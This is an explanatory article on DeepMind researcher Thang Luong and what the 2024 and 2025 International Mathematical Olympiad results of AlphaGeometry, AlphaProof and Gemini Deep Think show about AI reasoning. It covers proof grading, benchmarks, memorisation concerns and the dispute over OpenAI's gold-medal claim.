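# Thang Luong on what mathematics olympiad results show about AI reasoning

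## Who Thang Luong is and why he chose mathematics to test AI reasoning

Thang Luong is a Vietnamese computer scientist at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI research laboratory. Since 2024 he has led its Superhuman Reasoning team, which builds AI systems that solve hard mathematical problems. The team is best known for its results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's strongest pre-university mathematicians. Its systems reached silver-medal level in 2024 and gold-medal level in 2025. Luong thinks mathematics is the right place both to teach AI systems to reason and to test whether they can.

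### From translation to reasoning

Luong nearly competed at the Olympiad, but Vietnam sends only six students a year and he ranked eighth. "I was so sad. So, I quit math," he recalled in an alumni interview with the National University of Singapore, where he studied computer science from 2005 to 2009 and took up machine translation. He then went to Stanford University and finished a PhD in 2016.

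His best-known early work is a form of "attention" for translation. A neural translation model turns each word of the source sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and then writes the translation one word at a time. With attention, the model scores every source word for its relevance to the word it is about to write. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses the weighted average of the vectors as extra input, so it no longer has to rely on a single fixed summary of a long sentence. His official Google Research biography, *Thang Luong*, describes this "LuongAttention" as key to the 2017 upgrade of Google Translate.

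At Google he also co-founded Project Meena, a chatbot from 2020. Its developers trained it on filtered public social media conversations only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), an objective that did not reward it for being correct. They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Lower perplexity correlated with better ratings from human judges, who assessed whether replies were sensible and specific.

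Meena evolved into LaMDA, a later Google model. Luong later co-led the multimodal work on Bard (its handling of more than text). Google released Bard in early 2023 and renamed it Gemini in 2024.

He founded the reasoning team that same year. Its name is "Superhuman Reasoning" in both his Google biography and the speaker biographies for his talks. The Vietnamese news site VnExpress has "Superintelligence Reasoning" in its interview with him, Lam's *Vietnamese researcher at Google recounts 'four magical days' on developing math Olympiad* (2025), but this is probably a mistake, perhaps in translation.

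### Where his views are on record

Luong has made his case for mathematics in posts on X, in press interviews, and in blog posts and papers that he wrote with others. The VnExpress and NUS interviews are the most useful sources for his own opinions because he speaks for himself in them. A paper with twenty authors is weaker evidence of what any one of them thinks.

He has also given talks, but little of their content is publicly available. On 3 May 2024 he spoke at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, during a two-day event on AI, reasoning and mathematics. EPFL's programme lists only the title of his 45-minute talk, "AlphaGeometry: An Olympiad-level AI system for geometry".

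He also lectured to a University of Pennsylvania course on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. *Towards AI-Driven Superhuman Reasoning in Mathematics and Beyond*, the announcement by the sponsor, Turing, is undated. Its biography describes the 2024 silver medal as recent and omits the 2025 gold, so the lecture probably took place between the two. The abstract describes a talk on recent advances in AI for mathematics and his thoughts on improving the reasoning of existing systems.

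The latest talk took place in Singapore on 9 July 2026. The abstract, in NUS's *Towards AI Superhuman Reasoning*, lists the team's systems from AlphaGeometry to the research agent Aletheia. According to the abstract, he would also share his "thoughts for the future". No public recording of any of the three talks has been found, and the abstracts do not describe those thoughts.

### How the Olympiad works

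Each country may send up to six contestants. Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations*, they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators or computers. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42.

A team's leader and deputy leader negotiate their students' marks with coordinators from the host organisation. The two sides read the scripts separately, using a marking scheme that the jury of team leaders approved before the contest, then meet to try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 7 for each solution. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the jury.

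Luong considers this procedure important. In July 2025 he publicly objected that OpenAI's rival result had not been marked under the official guidelines, as TechRepublic reported in *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*.

The score needed for a gold medal depends on how that year's contestants perform, so an AI system that "wins gold" has reached that year's cutoff. Normally at most half the contestants win a medal, and the golds, silvers and bronzes come in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so roughly 8% of contestants win gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) gives the same figure. The actual share varies because many contestants tie on the same score. In 2025 the cutoff was 35 points, and 67 of 630 contestants reached it, nearly 11%.

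### Why a proof is harder than an answer

Most of the marks at an Olympiad are for the argument. For example, the sums of the first one, two, three and four odd numbers are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so it is easy to guess that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The guess is correct, but four cases do not prove that it holds for every *n*. A test that checks only the final answer would still give the guesser full credit.

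Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built a set of benchmarks around this problem. One contains 400 Olympiad problems with short answers, and another contains 60 problems that require a full proof, half basic and half advanced. Their simplified marking guide gives 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for the rest. The guide has no marks between 1 and 6, so a half-right proof earns little credit under it, though human markers could depart from it and give any whole number up to 7.

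| Model (2025) | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO version (Google) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning (OpenAI) | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

Newer models have long since overtaken all of these, but the gap between answers and proofs is still instructive. The columns cover different problems, so the lower scores on the advanced proofs may come partly from harder questions. But difficulty does not explain why the four models from outside Google also scored lower on the basic proofs than on the short-answer problems, since the basic proofs stop at medium Olympiad difficulty and the short-answer problems go up to the hardest level. Google's model did not score lower on the basic proofs, but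 its developers used both benchmarks while building it, so its scores are not an independent check.

Proofs are also harder to grade than short answers. Luong and colleagues had a language model grade the short answers, and it disagreed with human graders on only 9 of 800 solutions. They also built an automatic grader for proofs, but relied on human experts for all their main results on proofs.

Chen, Qin and Shu (2025) took the opposite approach in *RIMO*. To avoid the marking problem, they rewrote 335 IMO problems so that each has a single whole number as its answer, which a simple program can check without judgement. The program does not check the argument, so they needed a separate set of 456 problems with expert-checked solutions to test proofs.

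### Two ways of writing a proof

A proof can take two forms, and Luong's systems have used both. A natural-language proof is ordinary mathematical prose. Here is one for the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even:

> Let *a* and *b* be even. Then *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* for some integers *m* and *n*. So *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is even.

A formal proof makes the same argument in a precise computer language. In Lean, the language that mathematicians most often use for this, it could look like this:

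```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Int)
    (ha : ∃ m : Int, a = 2 * m)
    (hb : ∃ n : Int, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k : Int, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first four lines state the theorem that if *a* and *b* are each twice some integer, then so is their sum. The two lines that begin with "obtain" name those integers *m* and *n*. The last line gives *m* + *n* as the integer that is half the sum and uses "omega", a built-in procedure for whole numbers, to do the arithmetic.

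Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows, so nobody has to trust the writer. But somebody still has to check that the opening lines match the original problem, because if they contain a mistake, Lean will verify the wrong theorem. Human contestants write their proofs in prose, which doesn't require this translation. In prose, though, a confident sentence can hide a gap, and a reader has to notice it.

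### His reasons, and what they assume

Luong told VnExpress that the idea of teaching AI mathematics came naturally after the launch of ChatGPT and Bard. The chatbots could write poems and love letters, but he said "they mainly imitated human expression". He wanted Gemini to reason better, and mathematics "was the first area that came to mind". His love of the subject since childhood also played a part.

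This argument separates imitation from reasoning, which is hard to do in practice because a model can imitate proofs just as it imitates love letters. Luong said in the same interview that his team had trained Deep Think, the Gemini mode behind the 2025 gold, on a very large collection of multi-step solutions, including some from mathematics contests around the world. The team also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training adjusts it towards those that score well. This is a real change from Meena, because training can now favour a correct solution over a merely plausible one. It is still unclear whether the result should be called reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) described the science as "far from settled".

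He also values the discipline that proofs require. "To solve math, you really have to reason everything robustly," he told NUS, and he called the task "long-horizon, multi-step reasoning". Longer proofs leave more room for error. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step proof without a mistake only about 37% of the time. A system that does well on long proofs must therefore be either very reliable at each step or good at catching its own errors.

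Contest scores are good evidence that a system is rigorous in mathematics, but they cannot show that it would be equally careful in other subjects, for example with a medical history. An Olympiad problem states all its premises, and an expert can settle whether a solution is correct, whereas a doctor or a lawyer starts from incomplete and disputed facts.

Language models train on huge amounts of internet text, including many old contest problems, so a model that solves one correctly may be recalling the solution. New Olympiad problems avoid this, and Luong called them "the best test for AI" for that reason. Under the contest rules, proposed problems should be new and must not have appeared in any other competition, and everyone who knows the chosen ones must keep them secret until the contest is over. This safeguard only works if a model attempts the problems before they and their solutions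 spread online, so it doesn't apply to scores on past papers.

Luong and colleagues disguised older problems by changing numbers, renaming points, rewording questions and adding irrelevant details. Every model scored lower on the altered versions. Memorisation could explain the drop, but some of the changes were meant to make the problems more confusing, so part of it may reflect harder questions.

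Keeping a problem secret also doesn't guarantee that solving it takes a new method. For example, one of the disguised questions is based on a 2017 Austrian contest problem about three positive numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. The new version replaces them with *a* + *b* − *c*, *b* + *c* − *a* and *c* + *a* − *b*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides of a triangle. No model could have seen that exact text before, but the substitution is a standard trick that contest students learn, and a solver who knows it can recover the original in one line.

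Olympiad problems come from pre-university mathematics, and contestants prepare by practising on earlier ones. The choice of methods is especially narrow in geometry, which the Fields medallist Ngô Bảo Châu compared to chess, with "a rather small number of sensible moves at every step", in a comment that Trinh and Luong (2024) published in *AlphaGeometry*. Solving a new problem therefore shows that a system can pick out known techniques and combine them under pressure. That is a serious ability and most of what human medallists do, but an Olympiad seldom requires contestants to invent a technique.

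Luong's most ambitious reason concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people in every kind of intellectual work. In January 2024 he called advanced reasoning "the key prerequisite for AGI". Kahn (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems* that OpenAI and Anthropic were also racing to improve reasoning, as a crucial step towards human-level AI.

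A prerequisite for AGI need not be sufficient for it, so a system could write flawless proofs and still lack other things that AGI requires. Luong's claim must also be about reasoning more broadly, not Olympiad mathematics itself, because most people have general intelligence but could not solve a single IMO problem. Olympiad problems serve as a sample of that broader reasoning, so the claim depends on how representative they are.

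## AlphaGeometry and the 2024 silver medal: synthetic data and a symbolic engine

The first Olympiad system Luong worked on was AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024. It could attempt only plane geometry problems. Trieu Trinh, who had recently finished a PhD at New York University, led the research, and Luong was the principal investigator. AlphaGeometry is a neuro-symbolic system that combines a neural network, which proposes ideas, with a symbolic engine, which derives new statements from given ones by fixed rules.

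### How the two parts take turns

The engine starts from the premises of a problem and derives every fact it can. If the conclusion is among those facts, the search ends. Otherwise the language model proposes an auxiliary construction, a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention, and the engine tries again on the enlarged diagram. This loop continues until the engine reaches the conclusion or the system reaches its limit of 16 rounds (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*).

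Their simplest example is to prove that a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*. The engine finds no proof from the premises alone, so the language model proposes a new point *D*, the midpoint of *BC*. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* then have three matching pairs of sides (*AB* = *AC*, *BD* = *DC*, and the shared side *AD*), so their angles at *B* and *C* are equal. Because *D* lies on *BC*, these are also the angles of the original triangle. Real Olympiad problems take longer. Problem 3 from 2015 needed three auxiliary points and 109 steps.

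The engine has two parts. One applies if-then rules about geometric facts such as equal segments or points on a common line. The other treats all the known equalities between angles, ratios and lengths as one system of linear equations. For example, from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d* it can deduce that *b* = *d*, because *a* + *c* equals 2*b* by the first equation and 2*d* by the second.

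The engine is less strict than Lean. Mirek Olšák, who later worked on AlphaGeometry 2, explained on the Lean community's online forum that, to his knowledge, the engine relies on a numerical copy of the diagram for facts about how the points are arranged. Its proofs therefore cannot be translated directly into a formal proof language, where those facts would also need to be proved.

Trinh and Luong compared the two parts to "thinking, fast and slow", the title of a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who describes a quick, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. The language model corresponds to System 1, because it suggests constructions without being able to justify them, and the engine corresponds to System 2. The comparison fits reliability well but speed less well, because the engine usually finished within seconds or minutes on ordinary processors. Hard problems took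 long mainly because there were so many constructions to try.

### Making 100 million examples

The language model had to learn from examples, but few of the many geometry proofs people have written are in a form that a program can check. Lean had little Olympiad geometry at the time, and the specialised geometry languages could not express proofs that use tools from other fields, such as complex numbers. Trinh and colleagues blamed the shortage partly on translation difficulties unique to geometry. Joseph Myers, a two-time IMO gold medallist who formalises Olympiad problems in Lean, thought they were exaggerating the difficulties and that people had just done less formalisation in geometry.

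The team got round the shortage by generating both the problems and the proofs:

1. A program builds a random diagram from a fixed list of constructions, without using any human-written problem.
2. The engine derives every fact that follows from the diagram.
3. For each fact, a traceback procedure works backwards through the deductions to find the smallest set of premises it can that still proves the fact.

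The traceback also produces the auxiliary constructions. In a triangle *ABC*, for example, the altitudes from *B* and *C* cross at *H*. The engine uses *D* and *E*, the points where these altitudes meet the opposite sides, to prove that the line *HA* is perpendicular to *BC*. Stating the theorem doesn't require *D* or *E*, so the program moves them from the problem to the start of the proof, as if a solver had added them. The language model trains on text in the order premises, conclusion, proof, so it learns to suggest *D* and *E* from the statement alone.

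The team sampled nearly a billion sets of premises and ran the process on 100,000 processors for three days. After removing duplicates, it had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which about 9 million contained auxiliary constructions. The team pretrained the model on the full collection, then fine-tuned it on only those 9 million. The model had 151 million parameters, which was tiny even for 2024.

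This method also addressed the worry about memorised solutions, because the model was trained without human proofs and the team found none of its test problems in the synthetic data. The method still relied on human knowledge, since people who knew what Olympiad problems look like chose the list of constructions and the engine's rules.

Luong and Trinh saw a use for the method well beyond geometry, writing that training from scratch on synthetic data "could shape how the AI systems of the future discover new knowledge".

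### How much did the language model contribute?

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from the Olympiads of 2000 to 2022, and it solved 25. According to Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians*, the average contestant would have solved 15.2 of these problems and the average gold medallist 25.9. The researchers also tested older programs and cut-down versions of AlphaGeometry.

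| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing full proofs in prose | 0 |
| Wu's method (algebra on coordinates, the previous best) | 10 |
| Engine with if-then rules only | 7 |
| Engine with rules and algebra | 14 |
| Full engine, constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, constructions from hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning | 23 |
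| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine solved 14 problems without a language model, more than half of the final score of 25. Half of those 14 came from the new algebra component, which involved no machine learning. The language model added 11 problems, compared with 4 for hand-written rules for adding points, which had been around for years, so the gain from learning was closer to 7.

The gain may be even smaller. A later table in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 solutions for Sinha and colleagues (2024), who combined Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine. Their system uses no neural network and solves more problems than the average bronze medallist, who solves 19.3.

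Still, the language model mattered most on the hardest problems. The three solved problems with the lowest human scores all needed its constructions and exceptionally long proofs. The GPT-4 row is also good evidence that synthetic data helps. GPT-4 was far larger, yet its suggestions added only one solved problem, while a small model trained on synthetic examples added 11. The symbolic engine generated all of those examples, so it contributed to more than the 14 problems it solved alone.

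The comparison with gold medallists is less exact than the one between programs. Trinh and colleagues gave human contestants partial credit, so 4 marks out of 7 counted as 0.57 of a problem, but the programs got all or nothing, which put AlphaGeometry at a disadvantage. However, AlphaGeometry received its problems in a specialised language that could express only 75% of the IMO's non-combinatorial geometry, and some translations made the problem easier. In Problem 2 from 2002, contestants had to show that a point was the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle, not of a circle that touches the triangle from outside. The translated version left out this step, and Myers pointed out that contestants who failed to justify it could get at most 6 marks.

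The mathematician Heather Macbeth went through the whole test in the same forum discussion. She objected to four of the solutions, for example because the translation had dropped one direction of an "if and only if". She listed five problems that seemed to fit the language but were missing from the test. She put the score at "more like 21/32" and still found it impressive. Trinh replied that the comparison with humans was only meant to give an intuitive sense of the level, and regretted that the press had paid more attention to it than to the comparison with other programs.

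The press also gave a lot of attention to a more general theorem that AlphaGeometry found when its traceback showed that one premise of a 2004 problem was unnecessary. The theorem generalises only the translated version of the problem. The original asks for a proof that a point lies between *B* and *C*, but the new theorem guarantees only that it lies somewhere on the line through them.

### AlphaGeometry 2

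The second version extended the language to cover moving points, linear equations of angles and lengths, and questions that ask for a value. This raised its coverage of IMO geometry from 66% to 88%. The team also rewrote the engine, cutting its time on a benchmark from nearly 20 minutes to about 3.4 seconds. They replaced the language model with larger ones based on Gemini, trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Several searches ran in parallel and shared the facts they proved.

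Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry 2 on all the IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, which they split into 50 problems. It solved 42 (84%), compared with 27 for the original and 40.9 for the average gold medallist. This test was fairer than the first because the six problems that the language could not express counted as failures. It also included the five that Macbeth had missed. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 20 of 30 harder problems that experts had nominated for past Olympiads but juries had not chosen.

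The new engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems. The other 26 that the full system solved needed auxiliary constructions. Using only the language model's most likely suggestion, with no search, the system solved 2 of those 26. With 32 varied suggestions it solved 9, and the rest required a full search. The model's "intuition" was therefore not very accurate on any one guess, but it was useful because it narrowed an infinite choice to a list that the engine could check.

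The researchers also tested the language model without the engine. It had trained on whole proofs, so it could attempt them, but it completed none of the IMO problems. Most of its individual steps were valid or correct, and it made few grammatical errors. Larger models did no better than small ones. Chervonyi and colleagues took these results as support for the idea that language models could eventually work without outside tools, though they thought the tools would remain essential until models became faster and stopped hallucinating. The support is weak, because a single wrong step invalidates a proof. In a more encouraging second experiment, a model trained on the same data in ordinary English did as well as one trained in the specialised language, at least when the engine was still there to check its suggestions.

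### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried AlphaGeometry 2 and a second system, AlphaProof, on that year's six olympiad problems. AlphaProof covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics and writes its proofs in Lean. Thomas Hubert's team in London built AlphaProof, and Luong did not co-write its paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

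AlphaProof also needed more training problems than people had formalised, so a Gemini model translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. Lean checked its attempts, and the network learned from the results by reinforcement learning. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them before trying the original again.

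Some of the problems required an answer as well as a proof. For these, another Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that the two systems scored 28 points out of 42. Myers and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers marked the solutions.

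| Problem | Subject | System | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | None | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | None | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |

The score was one point short of gold. Only five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6. However, human experts first translated every problem into a formal language, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each of its solutions, far beyond the contest's time limit. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, told Roberts (2024) that speed depended only on how much computing power one was prepared to use. He may be right about the technology, but contestants would also score higher if they had three days.

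AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation. The problem relates an angle at the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle to the midpoints of two sides. Contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point, *E*, chosen to make the angle *AEB* a right angle. This created pairs of similar triangles that let the engine finish the proof.

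Luong told Roberts by email that AlphaGeometry 2 had "now surpassed the gold medalists in solving I.M.O. problems". Taken literally, this is wrong, because AlphaGeometry 2 could attempt only geometry, which typically accounts for two of the six problems and in 2024 accounted for one. It earned 7 of the combined system's 28 points, and that total still missed gold. The claim holds narrowly for geometry alone. In the later paper, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 problems to the average gold medallist's 40.9. That comparison does not cover the best gold medallists, and it uses mostly translated past problems.

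### Could the method work outside geometry?

Critics doubted that the method would spread. Its success depended on an engine that could derive and check everything in its field. Most fields have no such engine, and most important problems outside mathematics can't be checked this way. Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* argued that a language model in such a system doesn't need to understand a problem in any depth, because it can produce plausible suggestions for another program to check.

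Trinh and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that a new field would need a way to represent its objects, a generator of random premises, a symbolic engine and a traceback procedure. They gave examples from four other areas of mathematics in which the key step is also to introduce something new. But they acknowledged that each ingredient was hard to build, that combinatorics in particular had little formal groundwork, and that a good engine takes deep expertise. They left the attempt to future work.

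The later record mostly supports the critics. Geometric inequalities are close to what AlphaGeometry already did, yet Chervonyi and colleagues needed several pages to list the extra rules an engine would require, and did not add them. AlphaProof did not need a new engine for each field because it used Lean, which is general. But it relied on human-written problems and learned its first Lean steps from human proofs. Even then, its best result on past IMO combinatorics problems was 20%, against over 70% in algebra and number theory.

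Translating problems into the specialised language was another obstacle, though a shrinking one. Gemini eventually translated 33 of the 44 IMO geometry problems that the language could express.

In 2024, Luong was already leading work on a Gemini-based alternative that read the problems and reasoned in ordinary language. Google DeepMind tested it alongside the two formal systems and reported "great promise" but gave no score. His team used this approach at the 2025 Olympiad, training the model on human-written solutions. Luong thinks the formal and natural-language approaches may yet converge.

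## Gemini Deep Think in 2025: gold with proofs in ordinary language

In July 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold. Luong led the technical side of the project and coordinated it with his colleague Edward Lockhart. They reported that the model worked directly from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary prose and kept to the contest's time limit. IMO coordinators marked the proofs by the same criteria as students' work.

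Deep Think earned full marks on the first five problems and no points on Problem 6. Only six of the 630 contestants fully solved Problem 6, according to *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Twenty-six contestants finished ahead of the model.

The 2024 systems had scored 28, so the gain was seven points, the value of one problem. Deep Think also did not solve harder problems than its predecessors had. Only about 1% of contestants fully solved Problem 6 in 2024, which AlphaProof solved, while at least 16% solved each of Deep Think's five. These figures come from *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, which Google commissioned but Epoch AI controlled editorially. In a newsletter, *We didn't learn much from the IMO*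 (2025), Epoch AI blamed bad luck for how little the contest showed, because five of the 2025 problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

For Luong, the important change was that a single language model now did nearly everything itself, without the expert translation and days of computing that the 2024 result had required. "I once thought it would take long for AI to solve IMO problems," he told Lam of VnExpress.

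Yi Tay, who helped lead the model's training, explained in the Latent Space podcast interview *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* why the team abandoned AlphaProof: "If one model can't do it, can we get to AGI?" By that reasoning, 35 points from one general model matter more than the same score from several specialized models.

### What is known about the method

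Google published no technical description of the system with the result, only an outline.

Deep Think follows several lines of argument in parallel and can combine them before it answers. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of 16 will succeed about 97% of the time, but the system must still recognise which attempt is right. For a numerical answer, it can take a majority vote. Correct proofs rarely match word for word, so choosing between proofs requires a judge that can follow the argument. The notes to Tay's interview list voting, language models as judges and internal verification as general techniques, but Google has not disclosed which of them the Olympiad model used.

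The team also trained the model with reinforcement learning on data for multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving. Tay distinguishes "off-policy" training, in which a model copies solutions from elsewhere, from "on-policy" training, in which it writes its own, receives a score and learns from the result. He favors on-policy training, arguing that people learn from their mistakes and not by copying. Tay's distinction resembles the one Luong draws between imitation and reasoning. On-policy training requires a way to score each proof, and Google has not explained how it scored them.

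Luong and Lockhart wrote that Gemini also had "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" and some general hints on approaching IMO problems. It is unclear from their description whether the model trained on this corpus or could consult it during the contest.

About 30 former mathematics competition medallists worked with the team. According to NUS, their work helped expose weaknesses such as a tendency to rush. Shortly before the Olympiad, Luong persuaded three other teams and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to approve more computing power for a new training algorithm. The team had a week to implement it, and Luong told Lam that if it had failed, "everything could have collapsed".

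This human material is very different from AlphaGeometry's synthetic theorems, and it makes it harder to rule out that Deep Think solved the new problems by adapting arguments it had already seen. But human contestants also adapt arguments they have seen, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot reason.

### Why Luong wanted proofs and not just answers

Luong told Lam that earlier models had used mainly final answers, "but that does not reflect rigorous reasoning". Training that rewards only a correct final answer reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a proof.

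One of Epoch AI's tests illustrates the problem with a puzzle from the 2024 Olympiad about Turbo, a snail who must cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column hides more than one. Whenever Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top, but he remembers where it was. Solvers must find how many attempts he needs to be certain of getting across.

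Turbo needs only three attempts. On his first, he walks along the second row until he finds its monster. If the monster is not at the edge of the grid, on his second attempt he goes down the column next to it as far as the third row, steps sideways to the square directly below the monster, and walks straight down that column, which can't contain another monster. If he meets a monster in the third row before he can step sideways, he goes round the other side on his third attempt, because the third row has no other monster. A longer zigzag deals with a monster at the edge.

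Epoch AI posed the puzzle ten times to Google's publicly released version of Deep Think. It gave the correct answer, "three", four times, but its reasoning was completely wrong. It sent Turbo down two neighbouring columns and argued that some third attempt must succeed, without describing one. Grading only the final answers would have given it 40%, although it never solved the puzzle.

Luong and colleagues designed IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems, to catch this. Its 30 advanced problems make up five complete Olympiad papers. IMO medallists wrote 18 of these from scratch, six are altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems, and six come directly from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

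| Model (2025) | USAMO 2025 | Altered IMO 2024 | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Heavy (xAI) | 76.2% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 52.4% | 4.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 19.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| Gemini Deep Think, public version | 52.4% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO version | 69.0% | 76.2% | 61.1% |

Grok 4 Heavy did better on the USAMO than Google's gold-medal model but scored far lower on the new problems. Luong and colleagues took gaps like this as a sign of overfitting, where a model does well on problems like those it trained on but not on others. The evidence is suggestive but rough. The USAMO has only six problems, so one more solution raises the score by 17 points. Grok also failed to respond to three problems, which counted as zeros. But even if all three were new problems and it had earned full marks on them, it would have scored only about 28% on the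 new set, so the gap is probably real.

The team's automatic grader for proofs, which had a reference solution and marking guidelines, ranked models in much the same order as human experts did. It was less reliable on individual proofs, where it sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct but unusual solutions.

Models did worse without that help. Luong and colleagues asked them to sort single proofs into four categories, from correct to incorrect, with no reference solution. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54% of the time, and the IMO version of Deep Think did so 50% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Some of the mistakes were small, such as confusing a perfect proof with an almost perfect one, but Deep Think could not yet grade proofs reliably even though it could write gold-medal ones.

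### Language models and symbolic engines

Formal systems have a clear advantage here, since Lean automatically rejects faulty proofs. But the 2025 result encouraged researchers who think symbols should not be at the centre of an intelligent system. They include Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind, whose argument appears in The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols, reasoning*. Some advocates of neuro-symbolic AI want an exact symbolic solver to do the real reasoning, with a neural network as its assistant. Lampinen thinks this "gets things precisely backwards about real intelligence". He argues that mathematical notation and languages such as Lean are tools that people learn to use. A mathematician chooses the next step from a sense of what the symbols mean, because the rules permit too many steps to try them all.

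AlphaGeometry's record partly supports Lampinen's argument, since its engine needed a language model to find the useful constructions. But the language model also depended on an exact checker, and nothing in Lampinen's argument replaces that checker.

Deep Think used no symbolic tools during the contest, but Epoch AI noted that a Google representative has said AlphaProof generated some of its training data. AlphaGeometry may have contributed data too. Google's solution to the 2025 geometry problem relied on cyclic quadrilaterals, four-sided figures whose corners all lie on one circle, and this concept is built into AlphaGeometry. OpenAI's model solved the same problem with coordinates and more than 300 lines of algebra. Epoch AI suggested that AlphaGeometry data might explain the difference, but Google has not confirmed this.

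Marcus has long advocated hybrid systems, but he and Davis called gold-medal performance "awfully impressive" for an AI. They called an OpenAI researcher's comparison of it to the moon landing "preposterous". Their main complaint was about secrecy. Neither company had explained why its system worked so much better than earlier language models, so Marcus and Davis saw little reason to assume that the techniques would carry over to other kinds of problem.

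Luong and Lockhart wrote that Google was still developing its formal systems, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, and that they expected future agents to combine fluent language with "verified reasoning in formal languages". Luong also hopes that work on proofs will reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence.

### The dispute over OpenAI's medal

The proofs were in prose, so people had to mark them, which led to a public quarrel. On 19 July, two days before Google's announcement, OpenAI said that an experimental model had also solved the first five problems and scored 35. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that, of the two companies, only Google had officially entered. Luong considered OpenAI's claim to a medal unverified without official marking.

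The objection has some force because 35 was the cutoff for gold. If a strict marker had taken off one point for a small gap in a proof, the result would have been a silver.

Three former IMO medallists independently graded each of OpenAI's proofs and agreed unanimously on the scores. OpenAI also posted the proofs online, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), so any mathematician could check them. Marcus and Davis accepted all five as correct but found three much worse written than Google's. Luong later told Lam that OpenAI "did not publish the reasoning process". He can only have meant the model's working before it wrote the proofs, because the proofs themselves were public.

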